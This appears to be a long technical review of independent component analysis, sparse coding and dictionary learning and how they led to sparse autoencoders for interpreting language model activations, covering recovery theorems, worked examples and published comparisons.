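No algorithm can fix the failure in the last row of the table. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with equal variance depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of data is round and looks the same after any rotation. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the cloud only gets rounder. ICA can still handle a single Gaussian source, because once it has found all the others, only one direction is left.

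Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers. In a sample of 1,000 values with variance one, a single value of 10 adds 10⁴/1,000 = 10 to the average fourth power, more than three times the Gaussian value of 3. An algorithm that maximises kurtosis may then choose a direction because of one faulty measurement. FastICA therefore usually replaces the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, such as log cosh. For a value of 10, log cosh is about 9.3, compared with 10,000 for the fourth power.

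The most important limit of ICA for interpretability is that it can return only as many components as the data have dimensions, because its last step is a rotation. The earlier example of superposition had three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the features are independent and have equal kurtosis κ, the kurtosis of the data is κ/2 in every direction. Kurtosis therefore cannot be used to find the features, just as it could not if they were Gaussian. Some other measures can still identify one of the three directions, but the second component must then be at right angles to the first, and no feature lies in that direction. Hyvärinen and Oja's textbook describes extensions of ICA that handle more sources than measurements, which standard FastICA cannot do.

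ICA returns an answer even if its assumptions are false. Projection pursuit, an older statistical technique, looks for the least Gaussian directions in data because these tend to show clusters and other structure. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that the same computation yields independent components if the ICA model holds and projection-pursuit directions if it does not. A meaningful component is therefore not evidence of independence. This point was central to a later dispute about brain imaging.

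### Components of word meaning

In 2010, Timo Honkela, Hyvärinen and Jaakko Väyrynen borrowed ICA from signal processing to study language. They applied it to a table of how often words occur in different contexts and found components that people could interpret.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied FastICA to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model learns for words from the text around them, starting with a 300-dimensional set. After ICA, a few dimensions account for most of a word's meaning. For example, "ferrari" has large values on a component for cars and another for Italian things, and "kurosawa" on components for film and for Japanese things.

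Yamagiwa and colleagues used a word-intrusion test to check whether people would find the components coherent. The test adds an intruder, such as "hamster", to a component's top five words, such as "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os", and measures how clearly the intruder stands apart. ICA scored 1.57, against 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older method that rotates components to make them easier to interpret.

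They also ran ICA separately on word vectors for seven languages, with each language's vectors trained on its own texts, and used translations only afterwards to match the components. Components for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in every language. PCA components matched far less well across languages. Some of the ICA components also appeared in BERT, an early language model, and in several image models. Such agreement would be very unlikely if ICA rotated the data arbitrarily.

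But the agreement is only partial. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used the matched components to translate English words into five other languages, the top answer was right 19% of the time, against 1% for PCA and 85% for a least-squares map trained on translation pairs. ICA reached 43% on vectors that other researchers had already aligned across languages. The paper's description of ICA as comparable to supervised methods fits only one comparison well, in which each language's vectors were scrambled with a random rotation and scaling. A supervised method that allows only rotations then fell from 85% to 19%, level with ICA. ICA barely changed, because whitening undoes the scaling and the search for non-Gaussian directions undoes the rotation.

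### The baseline of 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) later used ICA as a baseline for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and compared the latents with the model's own coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. They scored every direction automatically. GPT-4 read five passages on which the direction was strongly active and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activity on ten other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

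The SAE latents scored far better in the early layers of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. Their lead shrank with depth. ICA scored about the same in layer 4, and the SAEs brought little improvement in the final layer. ICA was the best of the alternatives, and Cunningham and colleagues suggested why. Interference from many other active features should add up to something nearly Gaussian, so a real feature should stand out by its heavy tails. In support, they cited a mathematical result that finding a sparse, overcomplete dictionary can be recast as finding directions that maximise a sum of fourth powers, the quantity on which kurtosis is based. Their own data supported the idea only weakly. They reported the correlation between a direction's kurtosis and its interpretability score as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in the table.

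ICA ran on slower code and less data than the SAEs. The team could not find a version that worked on graphics processors, so they used slow CPU code from scikit-learn, a general-purpose library. They gave it about 4 million activations from the residual stream and 1 million from the model's neuron layers, while the SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million. Cunningham said the SAEs had 10 to 50 times as much data. That is plausible for the neuron layers, but the published figures imply a factor of 12 at most for the residual stream, which the main comparison used.

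### ICA Lens

In June 2026, Liu and Han argued in *ICA Lens* that researchers had underestimated ICA because standard software works poorly on language models. A few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest, and ICA is sensitive to such outliers. FastICA also normally counts as converged only when every component has stabilized, so a few that keep oscillating can prevent convergence even when hundreds of others have stabilized.

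To fix this, they first divide each activation by its own length before whitening. If a layer fails the strict stopping rule, they accept it once 95% of its components have settled and flag the rest as unstable. If that fails too, they halve the number of components and try again. The procedure runs on graphics processors. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers yielded a usable result from a million activations each, before any reduction in the number of components.

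| | Strict rule only | With the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2 | 6 |
| Normalised activations | 8 | 10 |

Normalisation had a larger effect than the looser rule, which is reassuring, since a looser rule is bound to pass more layers. But normalisation also means that features that were independent before are no longer quite independent. Dividing a token's activation by its length keeps the feature directions the same but divides the strengths of all the token's features by that length, so when one feature is very strong, the others become weaker.

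Convergence is also easy to achieve. With just 1,000 normalised activations, scarcely more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions, 9 of the 12 layers met the strict rule. An algorithm can converge on directions that a fresh sample would not reproduce, so brain researchers use a tool called Icasso to compare repeated runs.

Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small and to two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In all three, the components had far higher kurtosis than random directions, which shows little more than that the algorithm worked. The decoder directions of public SAEs also had raised kurtosis, which is more informative because the SAEs were not trained for it.

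They also measured how much preceding text a component needs. For each of a component's strongest examples, they fed the model only the last word, then the last two, and so on, until the component was again among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). This may explain the weak link between kurtosis and interpretability in 2023. A direction that responds to one word or a short phrase is easy to describe from a few examples, so automatic scores partly reflect simplicity.

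Human experts found usable labels for 142 of 150 randomly chosen components that had converged, and were highly confident of 127. A second expert tested those 127 labels with prompts written to activate the component and near-copies written not to. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a similarly structured sentence about when to leave a dinner. The second expert found 121 labels supported and six partly supported. These are good results, but they don't show which method gives more readable components, because no SAE latents were labelled in the same way.

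The direct comparisons come from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Its sparse probing test trains a linear probe on only the few components that best separate, say, world news from other news. ICA was competitive with public SAEs on all three models and beat PCA throughout. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

Targeted perturbation tests whether an edit affects only what it should. The benchmark trains a probe for each of several classes, deletes the components most associated with one class, and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the benchmark deleted a small or moderate number of components. With more deletions, the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better, partly because the same number of deletions removes a much larger share of ICA's smaller set of components. Liu and Han caution that this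 test is sensitive to its settings, and they do not base their argument on it alone.

ICA and SAEs recover related but different directions. The GPT-2 component for the word "after" has a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with its closest SAE latent, but that latent is the most active on the component's top example. Other components have no close SAE counterpart. SAE latents also tend to fire on single words, whereas one ICA component for finance stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

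ICA's main advantage is that it needs far less data than an SAE. Liu and Han used a million tokens per layer, while Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, used 4 to 16 billion to train each SAE. ICA's main limit is still the number of components. Liu and Han therefore propose using it for a first look at a model, to help researchers decide where an SAE is worth training. They have applied it only to the residual stream and token embeddings, not to the changes that individual layers make, and they leave comparisons with strong steering methods to future work.

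### Whether the 2023 test was fair

The test was unfair to ICA, probably more because of poor convergence than because of too little data. Without normalisation and under the strict rule, Liu and Han got usable results from only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers with a million activations, no more than with a thousand. If Pythia behaves like GPT-2, many of the components that Cunningham and colleagues scored may not have converged, and more activations would not have fixed that.

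Other evidence from 2023 favours the SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents scored about as well even when the dictionary was smaller than the number of dimensions. ICA's limit on the number of components therefore does not explain why it scored lower than the SAEs in the early layers. Their other main experiment, which swapped parts of the model's activations to change which name it predicted, also supports SAEs, but it is not evidence against ICA because it compared SAEs with PCA and did not test ICA.

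*ICA Lens* shows that a well-run ICA is a much stronger competitor to SAEs than the 2023 scores suggested. However, it does not repeat the original comparison, because it uses human labels and benchmark tasks instead of the automatic score, and tests other models instead of Pythia. Running the improved ICA on Pythia-70M and scoring it by the 2023 procedure would require few resources and would show how much of the SAEs' early lead was due to the software.

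## Sparse coding and dictionary learning

Sparse coding avoids ICA's limit on the number of components by assuming that only a few are active in any one input. The idea came from vision research, and engineers and mathematicians later worked out how to compute sparse codes and when they are unique.

### Natural images and the visual cortex

In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses recode their input to remove redundancy. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a list of pixel values contains a lot of repeated information. A more efficient code would describe the edges and other structures that produced the pixels. Barez and colleagues trace today's SAEs back to Barlow through the work described below.

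Olshausen and Field tested the idea on photographs of natural scenes in 1996. They cut the photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and described each patch as a weighted sum of 192 atoms, which started out random. For a patch x, a dictionary D and a code z, the quantity to minimise is

‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active atoms, and λ sets the balance between the two. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including this one, with similar results.

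The trained atoms were short, oriented stripes of light and dark, each in a small part of the patch. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to similar patterns. PCA components, by contrast, are waves that spread over the whole patch. The experiment showed that learning a sparse code for natural images is enough to produce such filters, but not that the brain minimises this objective. In 1997 Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar edge filters from natural scenes with ICA, so the exact form of the objective may matter less than the images' non-Gaussian statistics.

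### The objective as a most probable explanation

In a second paper, in 1997, Olshausen and Field allowed more atoms than dimensions and gave the objective a Bayesian reading. Suppose each patch is Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and each coefficient comes independently from a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|z|/β). By Bayes' rule, the most probable code for a patch is the one that minimises

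‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) + (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)/β

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the original objective with λ = 2σ²/β. The penalty should double if the noise variance doubles, and halve if typical coefficients are twice as large. Choosing λ is therefore an implicit claim about the noise and the strength of the features. The prior also treats the coefficients as independent, as ICA does. With a square dictionary and no noise, only one code fits each patch, and learning the dictionary becomes maximum-likelihood ICA.

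The Laplace prior in the Bayesian reading does not describe features that are usually absent, because a Laplace variable is almost never exactly zero. The zeros appear because the method keeps only the most probable code, and the prior peaks sharply at zero. This peak also pulls the other coefficients towards zero, which is called shrinkage. If an input is exactly twice one atom and λ is 0.4, the best coefficient is 1.8 instead of 2. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) correct for shrinkage by using the penalty only to select the atoms and then refitting their coefficients without it.

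### Finding the code

Even with a known dictionary, finding the code with the fewest active atoms is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Engineers use two kinds of shortcut.

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993, greedily picks the atom with the largest projection, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits all the chosen coefficients after each pick. Basis pursuit, from Scott Chen and David Donoho, instead finds the exact reconstruction with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. When the data are noisy, engineers minimise Olshausen and Field's objective with the dictionary held fixed. A standard algorithm for this, ISTA, alternates a gradient step on the reconstruction error with a step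 that moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. FISTA is a faster version.

With the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the signal (1.2, 1.6) is 2d₃. Its projections onto the atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so matching pursuit picks d₃ with coefficient 2, leaving no residual. Basis pursuit gives the same answer.

The signal (1, 1), made from d₁ + d₂, is harder to decompose. Its projections onto d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 1, 1 and 1.4, so both greedy methods pick d₃ first, even though the signal was made without it.

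| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.16 | −0.12 | 1.4 | 1.68 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Basis pursuit | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

All three methods rebuild the signal exactly, but none finds the true code. A better algorithm would not help, because any two of these atoms can be combined to build any signal in the plane, and a code with two active atoms is therefore never unique.

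### Learning the dictionary

Dictionary learning alternates between finding codes for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for those codes. In the example, suppose d₁ and d₂ are correct, but the current guess for the third atom is (0.8, 0.6). The signals are (1.2, 1.6) and (3, 4), and each code may use one atom. Both signals project most strongly onto the third atom, with coefficients 1.92 and 4.8. This leaves an error of (−0.336, 0.448) for the first signal.

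Olshausen and Field's update multiplies the error by the coefficient and adds a small multiple of the result to the atom. With a step size of 0.1 and only the first signal, the atom moves to (0.74, 0.69), and rescaling it to length one gives (0.73, 0.68). Without rescaling, the penalty would fall whenever the atoms grew and the coefficients shrank to match. The update has the same form as the LMS rule, with the coefficients in place of the filter's inputs.

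K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein introduced in 2006, makes larger corrections. For each atom in turn, it collects the signals that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction that best fits the remainders. Both signals in the example lie along (0.6, 0.8), so K-SVD moves the atom there in one step and changes the coefficients to 2 and 5.

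K-SVD goes through the whole dataset in every round. The online method of Julien Mairal and colleagues (2009) processes a few signals at a time and keeps two running totals, which record how often atoms are active together and how the signals vary with each atom's coefficient. It updates the dictionary from these totals alone, so it can discard old signals. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) states that the classical algorithms still do not scale to the millions or billions of tokens that language models require. SAEs train an encoder to predict each code instead of solving for it separately.

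All of these methods can also stop at a wrong dictionary that no small change improves. A low reconstruction error therefore suggests that the dictionary is correct only if no other sparse explanation fits the data equally well.

### When a known dictionary gives a unique code

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, meaning a set with a weighted sum of zero in which not all the weights are zero. In the three-atom example it is 3. If two different codes with at most k active atoms gave the same signal, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k atoms that sums to zero. Such codes are therefore unique whenever the spark is greater than 2k.

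The spark of an overcomplete dictionary in n dimensions is at most n + 1, and randomly chosen atoms reach that value with probability one. For the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, a spark that high would make codes with up to 1,152 active atoms unique. But this result assumes a noiseless signal, and a unique code may still be impractical to find. Computing the spark is also NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes, so checking the condition on a large SAE is impractical.

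Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, is easy to compute. It also limits the spark. If p atoms add up to zero, the others must cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each of the other p − 1 atoms can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, where μ is the coherence, so p must be at least 1 + 1/μ. Combining this with the spark condition shows that a code is unique if its number of active atoms satisfies

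k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Under this condition, basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit always find the code. In the three-atom example, μ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, so the guarantee covers codes with one active atom.

The restricted isometry property looks at groups of atoms instead of pairs. It requires that for every code with at most k active atoms,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. In other words, the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every sparse code. If it does so for the difference between any two codes, different codes produce clearly different signals, and a little noise cannot turn one into another. The example fails badly. The code with d₂ at 1 and d₃ at −1 has squared length 2, but it produces the signal (−0.6, 0.2), whose squared length is only 0.4.

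Checking this property would mean testing every group of k atoms, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has more than 10⁹⁶ groups of 40. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for groups formed by combining the active atoms of two observed inputs. Researchers can estimate from data whether this weaker condition holds, but it supports conclusions only about inputs like those observed.

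### The coherence guarantee at the size of real SAEs

A dictionary of m atoms in n dimensions must have a coherence of at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), the Welch bound. A dictionary that reaches this bound has the strongest possible guarantee for its size. The table applies the bound to Gemma 2 2B.

| Atoms in 2,304 dimensions | Lowest possible coherence | Most active atoms covered |
|---|---|---|
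| 16,384 | 0.0193 | 26 |
| 32,768 | 0.0201 | 25 |
| 73,728 | 0.0205 | 24 |

Adding more atoms changes little, because the bound approaches 1/√2,304, or 1/48, and the limit stays at 24. Researchers routinely go well beyond this limit. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports on SAEs for this model with about 16,000 and 32,000 atoms and between 40 and 320 active latents. In one of its two sets of probing tests, the version with 320 consistently did best.

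Real dictionaries also have much higher coherence than the Welch bound. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the most similar pair typically has a cosine of about 0.13, which lowers the limit to 4 active atoms. Trained SAEs can be worse. Nelson and colleagues point out that SAEs with non-negative latents often learn pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions, which brings the coherence close to 1. The guarantee then covers at most one active atom.

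None of this shows that the codes of such SAEs are wrong. The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it has to hold for the worst possible combination of atoms. One pair with a cosine of 0.8 lowers the limit to 1 for the whole dictionary, even for inputs that activate neither atom of the pair. Average-case results ask instead whether recovery succeeds for typical codes or typical dictionaries. In compressed sensing, a random dictionary allows recovery with high probability if

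n ≥ C·k·log(m/k)

where C is a constant. For 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this permits about 450 active atoms if C is 1, about 195 if C is 2, and only about 85 if C is 4. *From superposition to sparse codes* plots the boundary for several embedding sizes but leaves the constant out, so the plot cannot settle whether an SAE with 320 active latents is on the safe side.

Experiments on artificial data show how pessimistic the coherence limit can be. Choi and colleagues generated data in 768 dimensions from dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 random atoms, with about 60 active at a time. For these sizes, the Welch bound limits guaranteed recovery to at most 14 to 16 active atoms, and the likely coherence of random atoms, near 0.2, reduces that to 2 or 3. Yet their method, which solves for each code with FISTA, recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On the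 same kind of data, with every atom equally likely to be active, an SAE that keeps the 60 largest latents did well with 3,072 atoms but failed with 12,288. With the larger dictionary, the average cosine between its atoms and the true ones was only 0.18. The data contained enough information to recover the dictionary, so the failure must be due to the SAE.

These experiments have no noise, and atoms with similar directions are no more likely than others to be active together. Text may be less favourable, since related features tend to occur together and may also have similar directions. Nelson and colleagues tested part of this by sampling their artificial atoms in clusters. They trained SAEs several times on the same data and used orthogonal matching pursuit to compute codes from the learned dictionaries. For one type of SAE, the overlap between the active atoms of two runs fell from 0.91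 with evenly spread atoms to 0.68 with clustered ones.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn latents that are not sparse if too many are allowed to be active at once. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that SAEs on GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, began to learn many densely active latents when allowed about 256 active latents per input, and especially at 512. With that many allowed, keeping the directions of greatest variance, as PCA does, can compete with a sparse solution.

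*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns the coherence condition into a score for trained SAEs. It rewrites the condition as μ < 1/(2k − 1) and finds the highest quantile of coherence and sparsity at which it still holds. It also replaces the ordinary inner product with one based on the model's activations. On Gemma 2 2B and Wikipedia text, SAEs that always keep 50 latents active scored about 39 out of 100, while SAEs whose latents activate when they pass a learned positive or negative threshold scored 99.8.

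A high score does not guarantee unique codes, because a quantile leaves out the most similar atoms and the classical proof requires every pair to meet the condition. The low scores are also hard to interpret. With exactly 50 active latents on every input, the condition requires a coherence below 1/99 at every quantile. About 37% of pairs of random directions in 2,304 dimensions meet that bound under the ordinary inner product. A score of 39 may therefore reflect the choice of 50 latents more than the quality of the dictionary.

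### When the dictionary is unknown

*Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, describes two kinds of requirement for learning the dictionary along with the codes. The dictionary must have a suitable structure, such as a large enough spark, and the codes must be diverse enough. The theorems differ mainly in how much diversity they require.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied the square case, with as many atoms as dimensions and no noise. They assumed that each atom is active at random, independently of the others, and considered each atom's pattern of activity across all the samples. If two atoms are each active in 20 of 1,000 samples, and never in the same one, any mixture of their patterns is active in 40. The true patterns are the sparsest ones that linear combinations of the measurements can produce, so an algorithm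 can search for them directly.

This needs surprisingly little data. Earlier results required k + 1 samples of every possible group of k active atoms, which is about 450 million samples for 100 atoms with 5 active. Spielman and colleagues proved that a constant times n log n samples are enough to make the answer unique, and for n = 100, n log n is about 460. Their practical algorithm needs more, on the order of n² log² n samples. It also works only up to roughly √n active atoms, which would be 48 in 2,304 dimensions if the constant were 1. They present blind source separation as one application and cite ICA for the case of independent sources, so the link between the two traditions is documented. *BLISS* (2026) describes newer results for dictionaries that are not overcomplete. These results replace the random model with a geometric condition that the codes be sufficiently spread out.

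The central result for overcomplete dictionaries comes from Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011; journal version 2015). Hillar and Sommer assume that the true dictionary meets the spark condition, that every code has at most k active atoms, and that there is no noise. Given enough samples, any dictionary that also explains the data with k active atoms must then be the true one, apart from order and scale. They place no other condition on this second dictionary.

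The case k = 2 illustrates the proof. Signals made from atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and signals made from atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. Enough samples from each pair determine the planes, and the line where the two planes meet gives the direction of atom 1. The random version of the theorem needs k + 1 samples from every group of k atoms. For 10 atoms with 2 active, this is 3 × 45 = 135 samples. For 4,096 atoms with 40 active, it is more than 10⁹⁷, far beyond any collection of text. Hillar and Sommer note that much less data is often enough in experiments, but their theorem does not explain why.

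Their paper also describes an experiment that shows why a dictionary shouldn't be judged by its appearance. Random weighted sums compressed image patches to half their size before dictionary learning, and the learned atoms looked like noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches brought back the striped patterns that Olshausen and Field had found, which showed that the codes were right despite how the atoms looked.

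Nelson and colleagues adapt the theory to SAEs. If two SAEs reconstruct the data well and satisfy the weaker isometry condition, their dictionaries and codes must nearly match, provided the data is varied enough. For example, no two atoms may always occur together, and for every atom, some pairs of inputs must share only that atom. Features for opening and closing brackets could violate the first requirement in well-formatted code if they were active on the same tokens. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and its guarantee weakens as the reconstruction error grows.

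Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different atoms on the same inputs. Squires and Ravikumar derive the classical uniqueness result from their general framework and arrive at the same requirement, that different sparse codes must never produce the same activation.

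### What an optimal dictionary looks like

The uniqueness theorems assume that the data are sparse combinations of a known number of atoms. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) drops this assumption and derives conditions that any dictionary must meet to minimise the standard objective with non-negative codes.

Suppose a model represents "dog" and "labrador" as two perpendicular directions, and every labrador token activates both with strength 1. A dictionary with these two atoms incurs a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2 for each such token. Replacing the "labrador" atom with one that points halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a single coefficient of √2, about 1.41. The "dog" atom then activates only for dogs other than labradors. Interpretability researchers call this absorption, and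 they call it splitting when several narrow features completely replace a broad one.

The saving is possible because "labrador" never occurs without "dog". If it did, the new dictionary could rebuild a lone "labrador" only by subtracting "dog", which non-negative codes do not allow. Dorrell's general condition makes this precise. For two atoms, it subtracts the second feature's mean from its values and divides the results by the absolute value of the lowest one. The negative of the cosine between the atoms must then lie within the range these scaled values cover while the first feature is off.

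If "labrador" is on for 5% of tokens with strength 1, subtracting the mean gives −0.05 and 0.95, and dividing by 0.05 gives −1 and 19. If the first feature is unrelated to "labrador", both values occur while the first feature is off, and the range from −1 to 19 allows any cosine. If the first feature is "dog", only −1 occurs while it is off, because "labrador" is never on without "dog". The cosine would then have to be 1, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a feature that is on only when another one is, so an SAE's lack of a general "dog" feature is not evidence that the network lacks one.

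Dorrell also explains the pairs of opposite atoms. If a quantity varies along a single direction and is at its minimum more than half the time, the best dictionary gives it one atom. If it is at its minimum less often, the best dictionary gives it two opposite atoms, one for values above the median and one for values below. The result holds when λ is small. Because opposite atoms have an absolute cosine of 1, minimising the objective can produce a dictionary that the coherence guarantee excludes.

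Making the dictionary wider does not solve the problem. As with "dog" and "labrador", when an input uses two atoms, a single atom pointing straight at the input would incur a smaller sparsity penalty. With enough atoms, some optimal dictionary has a separate atom for every distinct direction in the data, measured from a central point. The uniqueness theorems avoid this by fixing the dictionary's size in advance. Researchers choose an SAE's size, so finding more features with a larger SAE does not show that the network contains that many.

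Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a public SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated it on the web text used for training or on English Wikipedia. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and became more common when Dorrell applied the SAE to layers further from the eighth. On French text, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical latent for words such as "as" and "like" was active. The theory covers ideal codes, not those of a particular encoder, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Passing the test suggests that training came close to an optimum, and failing it is an easily computed warning that the dictionary does not suit the data.

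## How dictionary learning became the sparse autoencoder

Researchers applied dictionary learning to word vectors before applying it to language models. Interpretability researchers kept Olshausen and Field's objective almost unchanged, but they trained an encoder to compute each sparse code in a single pass instead of solving an optimisation problem for it.

### From word vectors to transformers

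In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell used the online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues to turn tables of word contexts into sparse, non-negative codes. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues rewrote existing word vectors as longer vectors of mostly zeros, which made the dimensions easier for people to interpret.

In a 2018 paper, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued that this works because the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have. They called this linear superposition. They ran K-SVD with 2,000 atoms and allowed five per word. For "tie", the atoms included one for clothing and one for sports matches. In the same year, Anant Subramanian and colleagues decomposed word vectors with a sparse autoencoder, so both kinds of algorithm had been used on word vectors before anyone applied them to a large language model.

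Olshausen co-wrote a 2019 paper by Juexiao Zhang and colleagues on dictionary learning for word vectors, and a 2021 paper by Zeyu Yun and colleagues that applied the method to BERT's activations. Yann LeCun, who had worked on fast approximations to sparse coding since the 2000s, also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find an overcomplete dictionary after training, or combine the two. Later that year Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben partly replicated the result, and Smith extended the method to a six-layer model. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, one of the group's interim reports, still used the older name, "sparse coding", for the autoencoder method.

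Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, credit Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while their own team was still exploring several approaches. They list Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang and Yun as predecessors, though not Murphy, and thank Olshausen for comments on the paper. The citations and the people involved therefore document the borrowing from sparse coding. Trenton Bricken also came to the subject from neuroscience. His Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), includes the Anthropic paper as its fourth chapter. The third chapter describes how adding noise to the training images made a network's activity sparse and produced edge filters like those in the visual cortex.

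Bricken and colleagues used less of the theory. They took from compressed sensing the points that sparsity makes recovery possible and that the exact problem is NP-hard. In arguing for the method, they do not address when the data allow only one dictionary, the question Hillar and Sommer answered. They approached that question by experiment, training dictionaries on two transformers that differed only in their random starting points. A latent for Arabic script in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other, and the activity of the two had a correlation of 0.91.

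That latent is a good example of what the method was meant to find. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of other languages.

### Encoder and decoder

For an activation x, the autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues computes

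f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, W holds the encoder's weights, c is a list of offsets, and D is the dictionary, with columns of length one. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus λ times the sum of the latents. With non-negative codes this is Olshausen and Field's objective, apart from the constant b.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, so each latent had the same encoder and decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, which helps when atoms are similar. If two atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), for example, shared weights mean that an input equal to the second atom falsely activates the first latent at 0.8. A separate encoder row of (1, −1.33) for the first latent avoids this, because its dot product is 1 with the first atom and 0 with the second. The row's cosine similarity with the first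 atom is only 0.6.

Trained encoders behave similarly. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions tilted away from one another. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work on another one-layer model, measured a median cosine of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In the terms Haufe and colleagues used for brain imaging, the encoder direction is a filter and the decoder direction is a pattern.

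### A learned solver

Karol Gregor and LeCun had studied the replacement of a solver by a trained network in 2010, in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. They started from iterative solvers such as ISTA, which repeats the step

z ← threshold(Wx + Sz)

In ISTA, the dictionary determines both matrices, W and S. W projects the input onto the atoms, and S corrects the current code for what the active atoms already explain. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of rounds in advance and trained W, S and the thresholds to bring the result as close as possible to the optimal code. One version reached the same error as the algorithm it was based on with about a tenth of the computation.

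Gregor and LeCun stressed that their network, unlike earlier one-step predictors, could do some "explaining away". If one atom accounts for part of the input, the term Sz lowers the activations of competing atoms in the next iteration. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has no such term because it performs only the first iteration of the solver, with trained weights.

In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart, a one-pass encoder stops at the code (0.5, 0.5, 0) when the first two features are on with strength 1. An iterative solver then subtracts the code's reconstruction from the input and projects the remainder onto the features, which adds 0.25 to each of the first two values. Repeating this step takes each value from 0.75 to 0.875, and after ten rounds the error is below 0.001.

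Changing the weights cannot fix this. Let the first latent be ReLU(w·x + c), and let the feature directions be d₁, d₂ and d₃. The latent should equal 1 when the first feature is on, either alone or with one of the others. The inputs d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃ must therefore all give 1, so w·d₂ = 0 and w·d₃ = 0. Since the three directions add up to zero, w·d₁ = 0 as well. The latent then equals 1 for every input, even when the first feature is off.

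### The amortisation gap

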